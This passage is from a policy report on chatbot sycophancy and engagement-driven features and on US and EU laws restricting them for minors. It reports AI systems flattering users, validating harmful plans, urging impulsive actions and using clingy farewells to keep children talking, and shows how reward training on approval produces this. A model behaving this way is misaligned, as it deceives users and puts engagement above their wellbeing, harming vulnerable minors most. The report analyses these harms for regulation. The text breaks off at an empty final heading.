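During post-training, developers use human judgements and thumbs-up ratings to train a reward model that predicts which replies people will approve of. They then train the chatbot to give such replies more often. If people approve of agreement slightly more often than it deserves, the reward model scores agreement too highly, and thousands of rounds of training turn this mild bias into a habit of agreeing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as replies that exploit the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better.

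Developers try to prevent this by combining approval with other signals, such as accuracy and safety. The balance between them matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks whether to quit his job to sell an invention that won't work. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If each signal has half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Neither reply has changed, and nor has anyone's opinion of them. (These numbers are invented too.)

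Intent is therefore a poor test for sycophancy. A California bill includes effect as an alternative test by covering validation whose "primary purpose or effect" is to optimise engagement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar shift in weights happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April, and users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version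 of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

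OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, which the company's published principles already discouraged. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

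Interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees suggest that engagement played a part, as well as approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company tested several versions of the update and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

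If that account is right, OpenAI's staff used engagement to choose between candidate models, whereas Chai's software used it to choose between candidate replies. Return visits can shape a model that was never trained on them if the company keeps the version that brings the most users back. OpenAI defends the measure by arguing that people come back to a chatbot because it is useful. That is often true, but people may also come back because a chatbot flatters them, so the company can't tell from return visits whether a model is useful or flattering.

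The rollback reduced ChatGPT's flattery but did not end it. OpenAI went back to a March release that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was among those its chief executive had described as "too sycophant-y and annoying". In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These events suggest that removing flattery hurt OpenAI's business, though they don't prove that the company brought flattery back to reach the goal.

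OpenAI's first statement on the affair was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users tire of flattery, but much less if they keep liking it.

### What sycophantic advice does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) offers the best evidence on how people respond to sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

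| Prompts | Models' average endorsement |
|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | 48 points above the human rate of 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 47% |

The headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is easy to misread. It appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. The Decoder reads the results for advice questions that way too, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human baseline. On those questions the average model would then have endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. (Older reports give 50%, from the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which also lacked one of the three experiments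 described below.)

In another respect, the figure may overstate the problem, because the rate counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 advice questions, so most of its replies took no explicit side. Cheng and colleagues counter that people often read a neutral reply as agreement. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

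The three experiments involved 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and half used one that wasn't sycophantic.

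After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

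People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live study they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer that trains on ratings or keeps the model people return to will therefore tend to select the chatbot that gives worse advice.

Neither giving the reply a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person had written it significantly changed how far they thought they were in the right. Sycophancy therefore seems to be a separate problem from the relational features described earlier. A chatbot with no name, backstory or professed feelings could still persuade a teenager that she has nothing to apologise for.

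Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. There was no neutral condition, and the alternative to the sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live study, nobody established who had been at fault, so extra confidence was not always a mistake. The "dependence" in the title is also based on trust and a stated wish to return after one conversation, which do not show that users were unable to stop. OpenAI's test of HH points in the same direction and measured what people did, but the public knows the result only through employees' accounts.

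### Notifications, streaks, variable rewards and paid intimacy

Other retention features, borrowed from mobile games and social media, work outside the conversation. Push notifications interrupt users at times the operator chooses. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day, so the user has something to lose by staying away. Both probably work on chatbot users as they do on users of games and social media. Notifications from a companion may work even better, because "How did the test go?" reads like a message from a friend and feels rude to ignore. But no published experiment appears to have tested either feature by switching it on and off in a companion app.

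A variable reward is one whose timing or size the user can't predict. Mid-twentieth-century animal experiments showed that unpredictable rewards sustain a behaviour for longer than regular ones, and slot machines depend on the same effect. Chatbots are partly unpredictable too, because a language model usually draws each reply at random from many possible ones. The same message can get a dull answer or a delightful one, and a regenerate button lets the user try again.

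It is less clear that unpredictable replies keep people coming back. In Chai's 30-day trial, more users returned when they got replies they were less likely to regenerate. One would expect the opposite if unpredictability were the main attraction, but the trial didn't vary unpredictability itself, so the result isn't conclusive. Chai has better evidence that slower replies shorten conversations. One second of added delay shortened them by 3%, and two seconds by 6%.

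Paid intimacy means charging for closeness, for instance by putting romantic or erotic messages behind a subscription. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Replika was using OpenAI's model at the time. A user who is asked to pay on the first day can easily try another app, but after six months, paying is a condition for keeping a relationship. Karpas reports that researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, include "coercive monetization" in their catalogue of dark patterns in chatbots. Forum posts can't show how many people pay for this reason, or whether paying deepens their reliance.

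Research has concentrated on what chatbots write because outsiders can collect it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a benchmark that found dark patterns (designs that steer people against their own interests) in about half of conversations across 14 models. Researchers can't study notifications or prices this way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that companies rarely monitor addiction on their own platforms. An operator could learn a lot within a month by turning off notifications for a random tenth of its users, then checking which of them still came back and which were relieved. No operator seems to have published the results of such a test.

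## Banning relational features for minors, or banning minors' access

Some lawmakers don't want to wait for operators to run such tests and would protect children from these features through either a feature ban or exclusion. A feature ban lets minors use a chatbot but forbids the operator from giving them certain relational or retention features. Exclusion keeps minors off AI companions altogether. New York enacted a feature ban in October 2026, and the European Commission has proposed a looser one. The best-known exclusion bill in the United States is the GUARD Act, which a Senate committee has approved.

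### The case for prohibition

Supporters of both approaches argue that children are less able than adults to discount expressions of affection from a machine. A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026 states that minors are "especially likely to misunderstand" that a chatbot is not human, because their cognitive, emotional and social abilities are still developing.

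An open letter to lawmakers, with about 1,200 signatories, appears in Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025). According to the letter, children learn empathy and emotional regulation through attachment, and companions "do not just mimic care, they displace it". A teenager who practises friendship on a machine designed to agree with her gets no practice at compromising or standing up for herself.

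This could happen even to a child who knows that the chatbot is software. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed suggest that understanding what a chatbot is may give only limited protection. But adults become attached to chatbots too, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether children are worse at discounting simulated affection. The claim is plausible, but it relies more on developmental theory than on direct comparison.

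Supporters also worry about exchanges that look harmless one at a time. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. After months of this, the child may rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

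Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting the New York bill, describes a similar drift in children's use of general-purpose chatbots. It says children who start with homework and move on to personal matters are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend, which "makes harm harder to recognize". Supporters want the law to ban the features that make this drift possible.

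Finally, they doubt that companies will give up features that make money. Chatbots "learn what keeps a child hooked", according to the open letter, and many companies build them for profit. Sacha Haworth, executive director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026), recommended New York's bill partly because the regulated industry had not written it. OpenAI pushed for more daily users after it made ChatGPT less flattering, which gives this argument some support. A company that drops such features also risks losing users to one that keeps them, whereas a ban applies to every company at once.

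The argument for a law is weaker for features that annoy people, such as the clingiest farewells, because operators already have some reason to remove them.

### What New York's S9051B prohibits

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S9051B with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners among the bill's supporters, and the state Senate passed it unanimously in June 2026, as Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, giving operators about nine weeks to comply before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

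The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law therefore covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as AI companions. It applies to the operator, including its affiliates and owners. A developer that only licenses its model to someone else's app appears not to be covered, even though much of a chatbot's warmth comes from the developer's training. The app's operator would have to suppress that warmth with its own instructions or filters, or choose another model.

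The law prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. It lists them from (a) to (l) without grouping them, although their aims differ.

| Aim | Category | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it passing for a person or a friend | (a) | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| | (b) | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
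| | (c) | Present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals |
| | (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| | (h) | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| Limit what draws the user in | (d) | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy |
| | (e) | Ask about or discuss the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
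| | (f) | Use personal information from more than twelve hours ago or from an earlier session |
| | (k) | Optimise engagement at the expense of its own safety guardrails |
| Block dangerous content | (i) | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| | (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help |
| | (l) | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

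Gonzalez's original bill was stricter in some ways than the final text. Her announcement, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, describes a ban, absent from the final text, on outputs suggesting that a chatbot has "pronouns". This might have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I".

An operator breaks the law if a feature does any of these things "at any point" in an interaction with a minor. The attorney general does not have to show that the child became dependent or was harmed. This makes it possible to act against features whose harm builds up slowly, without waiting for the harm or proving what caused it. But the law also bans these features where they do no harm. For example, an app that let pupils question a lifelike Cleopatra for history homework would seem to breach category (a).

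The reply from "Leo" to the 14-year-old who had a bad day shows how the categories would apply. "Oh no, I hate that" professes an emotion, and "I had days like that at school too" gives the character a human past, so both would breach (a). "Is it Priya again?" uses a note from an earlier session and would breach (f). "What are you feeling right now?" probably breaches (e), although the operator could argue that she had raised the subject herself. "I'm here all night" might be a promise of friendship under (b) or just a statement that the service is available all night.

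Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, raises the same difficulty, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### The twelve-hour rule on personal information

Category (f) covers information about the user's health or well-being, and "matters personal to the user". The chatbot may not use this information if the user supplied it more than twelve hours earlier or "in any previous user session". Either condition is enough to bar its use. If a girl tells a chatbot at 8 p.m. that she has argued with a friend, the chatbot may not use that information in a new session at 9 p.m., or after 8 a.m. the next day even if the session is the same.

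| What she does next | When the chatbot refers to the argument | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | 10 p.m. | Yes |
| Closes the app and starts a new session | 8:30 p.m. | No, because she said it in an earlier session |
| Leaves the same session open overnight | 9 a.m. | No, because 13 hours have passed |

As the second row shows, the session limit usually applies first, and the twelve-hour limit matters only in very long sessions. The law does not define a session, so it is unclear whether reopening a saved chat starts a new one. If it does, the operator would have to remove the user's earlier personal remarks before the model processed the chat again, because chatbot software normally resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message.

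The rule restricts only the use of such data. Gonzalez's announcement described the original bill as covering "storing and use", but under the final text an operator can apparently keep the note about the argument as long as the chatbot doesn't draw on it. Use would include adopting a gentler tone because of the argument without mentioning it, though an outsider would struggle to detect this from the reply. The chatbot can probably still use impersonal details, such as which chapter a class has reached. The text makes no exception for safety, so a chatbot could not draw on a suicidal remark from the night before.

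New York had already used some of these traits for another purpose. Its 2025 law on AI companions, Article 47 of the General Business Law, defines a companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions and asks unprompted questions about emotions. The governor's notice, which appears in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, also describes companions as remembering personal details. Since November 2025, operators of products that meet the law's definition have had to direct suicidal users to crisis services and regularly interrupt long sessions with notifications.

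From January 2027, an operator is prohibited from offering the same traits to minors at all. An operator that removed them might fall outside the 2025 definition, which may be one reason S9051B covers any adaptive chatbot, not only companions. The older law remains in force alongside it.

### Age, exemptions and penalties

New York's law in effect treats every user as a minor by default. An operator can offer the prohibited features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is an adult. Until state regulations set detailed rules, the operator may accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult.

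The operator must offer more than one method of age assurance. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator can use the information it collects only to check age, and must normally delete it right after the attempt. Adults who refuse the check can still use the chatbot, but only the version meant for minors. The law therefore also changes what many adults see, and its effects depend heavily on how accurate the checks are.

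The law exempts systems that a business uses internally, customer-service chatbots, and systems that only provide efficiency improvements, research or technical help. Customer-service, research and technical chatbots are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. A shop's chatbot that can only handle returns would be exempt, but ChatGPT would not, because it will discuss almost anything.

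Only the attorney general can sue under the final text, whereas the original bill also let users sue. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, compared with $5,000 in the version that Common Sense Media's fact sheet describes. They can also order a company to stop the violation, repay money, give up its profits, and destroy data it obtained unlawfully and algorithms trained on that data. A company can't avoid liability through its terms of service.

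The text does not specify whether a violation is a message, a conversation or a user. Sending 40 prohibited messages to one user could cost an operator $1 million if a court counted messages, but no more than $25,000 if it counted users. That difference could decide whether the penalty matters to a company the size of OpenAI.

### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

Article 14 of the European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would apply the same duties to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. According to Roeingh, Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

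A provider would breach Article 14 only if its chatbot both simulates a relationship and does so in a way likely to make minors dependent. A single "I missed you" shown to a minor would be unlawful in New York, whereas under Article 14 a regulator would have to consider the message's effect in combination with the rest of the design. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Her description fits New York's law better than her own proposal, which, as Roeingh reads it, does not ban companionship itself.

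Article 14 follows the theory of gradual harm more closely than New York's list does, but it is harder to apply because the provider has to predict dependence. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The article also doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training can make a chatbot consistently empathic and agreeable.

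Providers would have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and keep monitoring it afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. The exemption is odd if the harm becomes visible only after months of use, because a company with a few dozen employees could attract many young users to its companion app.

Article 14(1)(b) would by default forbid a chatbot to use information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later ones. The reason, given in Recital 32 of the proposal's explanatory preamble, is that memory that persists between conversations lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Article 14 covers more information than New York's rule, which covers only health and personal matters, but it is more lenient in other respects. The words "by default" imply that someone could turn memory on,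 and the provider can use earlier information where safety requires it, so a chatbot could take account of a suicidal remark from the night before.

The proposal also restricts chatbots embedded in social networks, video-sharing platforms and games. Platforms could not activate them automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make it easy to opt out. New York's law has no equivalent. These rules could affect more children than the rules on dedicated companions. In the French survey that Galissaire describes, 23% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI embedded in social media, a larger share than used companions. Of the teenagers who used embedded AI, 57% said they spent more time on it than they would like, almost the same share as among teenagers who used companions.

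Article 14 is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, have yet to agree on a text. Public feedback closed on 26 November 2026, and the Commission will summarise it for both institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

They will also have to fit it around existing law. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their safety. She expects a forthcoming Digital Fairness Act to cover many of the same design practices.

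### Keeping minors off AI companions altogether

The GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would bar under-18s from AI companions and require platforms to verify users' ages. In May 2026, a Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber, clearing the way for a vote. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

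The GUARD Act is one of several competing proposals in Congress. In June the House passed a package called the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the European act of the same name, according to the R Street Institute's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Two House Democrats have proposed a feature ban instead. Whitford (2026) reports that their bill would require developers to disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence.

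Any law that excludes minors has to define what it excludes them from. One U.S. House bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Character.AI clearly fits this definition, but OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as a tool and that some teenagers have chosen to confide in it.

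Lawmakers can avoid arguments about purpose by basing rules on what a chatbot can do. California's AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable of" conduct such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, or validating the child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. Connecticut's test also depends on what a chatbot is "capable of".

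Newsom's concern arises because language models can produce almost any text. An operator may be able to show that a harmful reply is rare, but will find it much harder to show that one is not foreseeably possible. AB 1064's supporters could answer that "foreseeably" rules out far-fetched cases, and that a company which can't make its chatbot safe for children shouldn't offer it to them. New York borrowed parts of AB 1064, including the rule against putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, but it penalises features for what the chatbot says rather than for what a determined tester might get it to say. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that relies on risk assessments and independent audits instead.

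In Europe the debate has been about minimum ages. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video-sharing platforms. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* says that those aged 13 to 16 could use them with a parent's consent. In July 2026 a report commissioned by the European Commission recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

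The proposed KIDS Act sets no minimum age for chatbots, although TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported shortly before its publication that the draft would exclude under-15s from them. The proposal would require only that parental tools enable and control chatbot access for under-13s. On certain social media services, it would generally prohibit children under 13 from holding accounts and allow 13- and 14-year-olds only accounts that a parent supervises. Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old should be able to use an AI companion with a parent's permission but not hold a social media account. She accepts that the two may carry different risks, but wants evidence for treating companions more leniently.

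Britain is considering a narrower age limit that would apply to "intimate functionality". Critics object that the limit may not cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even when people use them as companions, if the term means only features designed for sexually explicit interaction. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* adds that sexual content was never the main source of harm.

The psychiatrists and others who signed the open letter want companions banned for everyone under 18, with "real age verification" and no AI "friends", "partners" or "playmates". They would let minors use general-purpose chatbots within limits. Their other demands include turning off long-term memory by default, detecting and interrupting emotional dependency, and switching off embedded chatbots unless parents opt in. The demands on memory and embedded chatbots resemble parts of Article 14. The signatories want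 both a ban on companions for minors and restrictions on features elsewhere, which suggests that a legislature could combine the two approaches.

Their clinical argument is that a companion that mirrors a distressed user's emotions turn by turn and seeks to agree may reinforce dangerous thinking that a friend or therapist would interrupt. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy offer some support for this, but they tested only adults in ordinary disputes. The letter also links suicides to companions, but those cases mostly rest on allegations that no court has decided.

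Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) makes the case in terms of public health. It identifies three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design and disruption to children's social skills. Most legislation deals only with the first, and the measures that would address all three are "currently understood as bans". Drugs and medical devices must be shown to be safe before they reach the market, and Brookings argues that information technology's exemption from this requirement is no longer justified. On this view, children could be excluded by default until a company showed that its companions were safe for them.

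### Why some supporters of feature bans stop short of exclusion

Some of the groups that backed New York's bill also want children to keep using chatbots. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference called them "powerful learning supports" for students who have no teacher or parent at hand. The state branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness warned that AI is no substitute for care, but accepted that some tools can help people who use them responsibly. These are good reasons not to ban chatbots in general, but they count less against the GUARD Act, unless its definition of a companion turns out to include the chatbots children use for homework.

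*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defends AI companions, arguing that young people use them for advice, emotional support, practising social skills or fun, and that most "don’t confuse them with a friend". *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), also from ITIF, recommends parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards instead of blanket bans. Even if ITIF is right about most young people, a ban on minors' access could still be justified to protect a vulnerable minority, but it would also take companions away from many who are not at risk.

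A ban on relational features can also cover products that a ban on minors' access would miss. Adam Raine and Mathias Habib used ChatGPT, which a law against products "designed to" simulate friendship might not cover. New York's categories apply to the same sentence whichever chatbot produces it. An adult who refuses an age check would lose access to companions entirely under the GUARD Act, but in New York would keep one with fewer relational features.

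Supporters of exclusion can reply that chatbots would keep much of their appeal without the listed features. As Roeingh notes, a chatbot that is consistently empathic and agreeable can feel like a friend without calling itself one. Regulators would also have to enforce a feature ban across millions of private conversations, whereas exclusion requires the operator only to determine correctly whether each user is a minor. Common Sense Media seems open to both positions. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called New York's law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country", and has also argued that nobody under 18 should use "unsafe" AI companions.

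For a product like Character.AI, the two approaches may have much the same effect. New York would let a 15-year-old keep using it, but the character could not claim to be human, profess feelings, call itself her friend or bring up worries she mentioned the day before. Few teenagers may want to use that version, and the operator may find it cheaper to turn them away. The choice matters much more for ChatGPT, because it could still teach teenagers subjects like algebra without relational features.

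## Requiring reasonable care, protective defaults and audits

New York's S9051B penalises an operator whenever its chatbot gives a minor a prohibited reply, however hard the operator tried to prevent it. Most other states with chatbot laws instead require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain replies. California will also require risk assessments, protective default settings and independent audits.

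### The case for regulating the process

No operator can guarantee that its chatbot will never produce a given kind of sentence, because chatbot replies are partly random. A chatbot that sends minors 10 million messages a day and breaks a rule once in every 100,000 messages would break it 100 times a day. Under a reasonable-measures duty, a court would ask whether the operator had looked for such replies and what it did when it found them. This duty is fairer to a careful company, but it also lets a careless one argue that it did enough.

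Evidence about which features cause harm is also limited and changing. A legislature that lists features in 2026 may choose the wrong ones and would have to amend the law to correct the list. An operator that must assess risks before each major update can take account of new research sooner.

Audits can also reveal company decisions that don't show up in any single message. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. An auditor reading the test records might have noticed that gap, which a list of banned phrases would not have exposed. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to undergo independent audits and keep safety decisions separate from revenue goals, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis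 of a draft of California's newest law.

### SB 243 and the three-hour reminder

California's first law on the subject, SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The Assembly committee's staff read this definition as including general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

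SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. For users they know to be minors, operators must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, they must remind these users to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

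A child who talks to a companion for less than three hours at a time would never see that reminder, and an operator that doesn't know the user is a minor doesn't have to send it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a stricter earlier draft of the bill required operators to send all users reminders every three hours and to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. TechNet, a technology trade association, says that early versions also required third-party audits and that legislators removed this requirement after discussions with the industry.

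### Adam's Law

SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the bill passed the state Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The bill changed considerably over the summer, so descriptions of the June draft are unreliable guides to the final law.

| Provision | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Final law |
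|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents to memory | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off by default at all hours |
| Time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours per day | One hour per session, two hours per day |
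| Sycophancy | "Excessively sycophantic" responses | Excessive praise or flattery |
| Independent audits | Every year | First by 1 January 2029, then every two years |
| Audit reports | Sent to the attorney general | Summary sent; full report only on request, for cause |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not available |

Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the chaptered text of SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and gives no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin. SB 243's suicide protocol remains in force.

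Before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, an operator will have to assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must record its methods and results, cite the research and public tests it consulted, and justify any decision to rely on public tests alone. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

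Emotional dependence is not on the list. Operators have to assess it only where it could amount to severe psychological harm, so a chatbot that made many children mildly reliant on it might pass. An earlier draft also required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of such harm to minors. This duty would have applied to the chatbot's safety as well as the operator's efforts, but legislators dropped it, according to successive summaries of the bill (CalMatters, 2026).

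### Defaults that only a parent can change

An operator's default settings for children will have to turn off persistent memory and push notifications, limit a continuous session to one hour, and limit total use of its companion chatbots to two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can change any of these settings. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

Under these rules, "Leo" could not ask the 14-year-old whether her bad day was about Priya again unless her parent had switched memory on, and in New York even a parent could not authorise the question. California's definition of memory also excludes information needed for a child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception.

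The rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator can store their conversations so they can continue them later, provided it does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to let an operator switch memory on by default for this age group if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

The time limits may be both too loose and too strict. The law sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child might reach the one-hour limit and start again immediately. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account could lose access to ChatGPT after two hours of homework. How much such limits change children's behaviour is uncertain, but turning notifications off at least removes the interruption without requiring the child to do anything.

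### What the chatbot should not say

Adam's Law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct, several of which concern relational or retention features. A chatbot should not claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulate romantic interest, claim a special understanding of a child, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. It also should not discourage breaks, suggest that the child needs to return often, or ask for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship.

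The rule on breaks would cover many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, such as "You're leaving already?" The farewell that kept people talking longest, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", is a less clear case because it never tells the user to stay. An operator could discover the problem by testing how long children stayed after each kind of farewell, but would miss it by searching only for explicit pleas.

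The June draft covered "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as those that validated the user in a way that served engagement and were likely to substantially undermine the user's autonomy. The autonomy test came from California's definition of a dark pattern. Industry groups called the term "excessively sycophantic" pejorative and the test subjective. The final law instead refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

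The final wording is easier to apply to a single reply, because nobody has to establish the reply's effect on engagement or autonomy, but it covers less. If a teenager describes a quarrel that was her fault and the chatbot tells her she has nothing to apologise for, it has not praised or flattered her in the ordinary sense, so the wording may not cover the reply. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies of that kind made adults less willing to repair a relationship.

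### Audits, penalties and private suits

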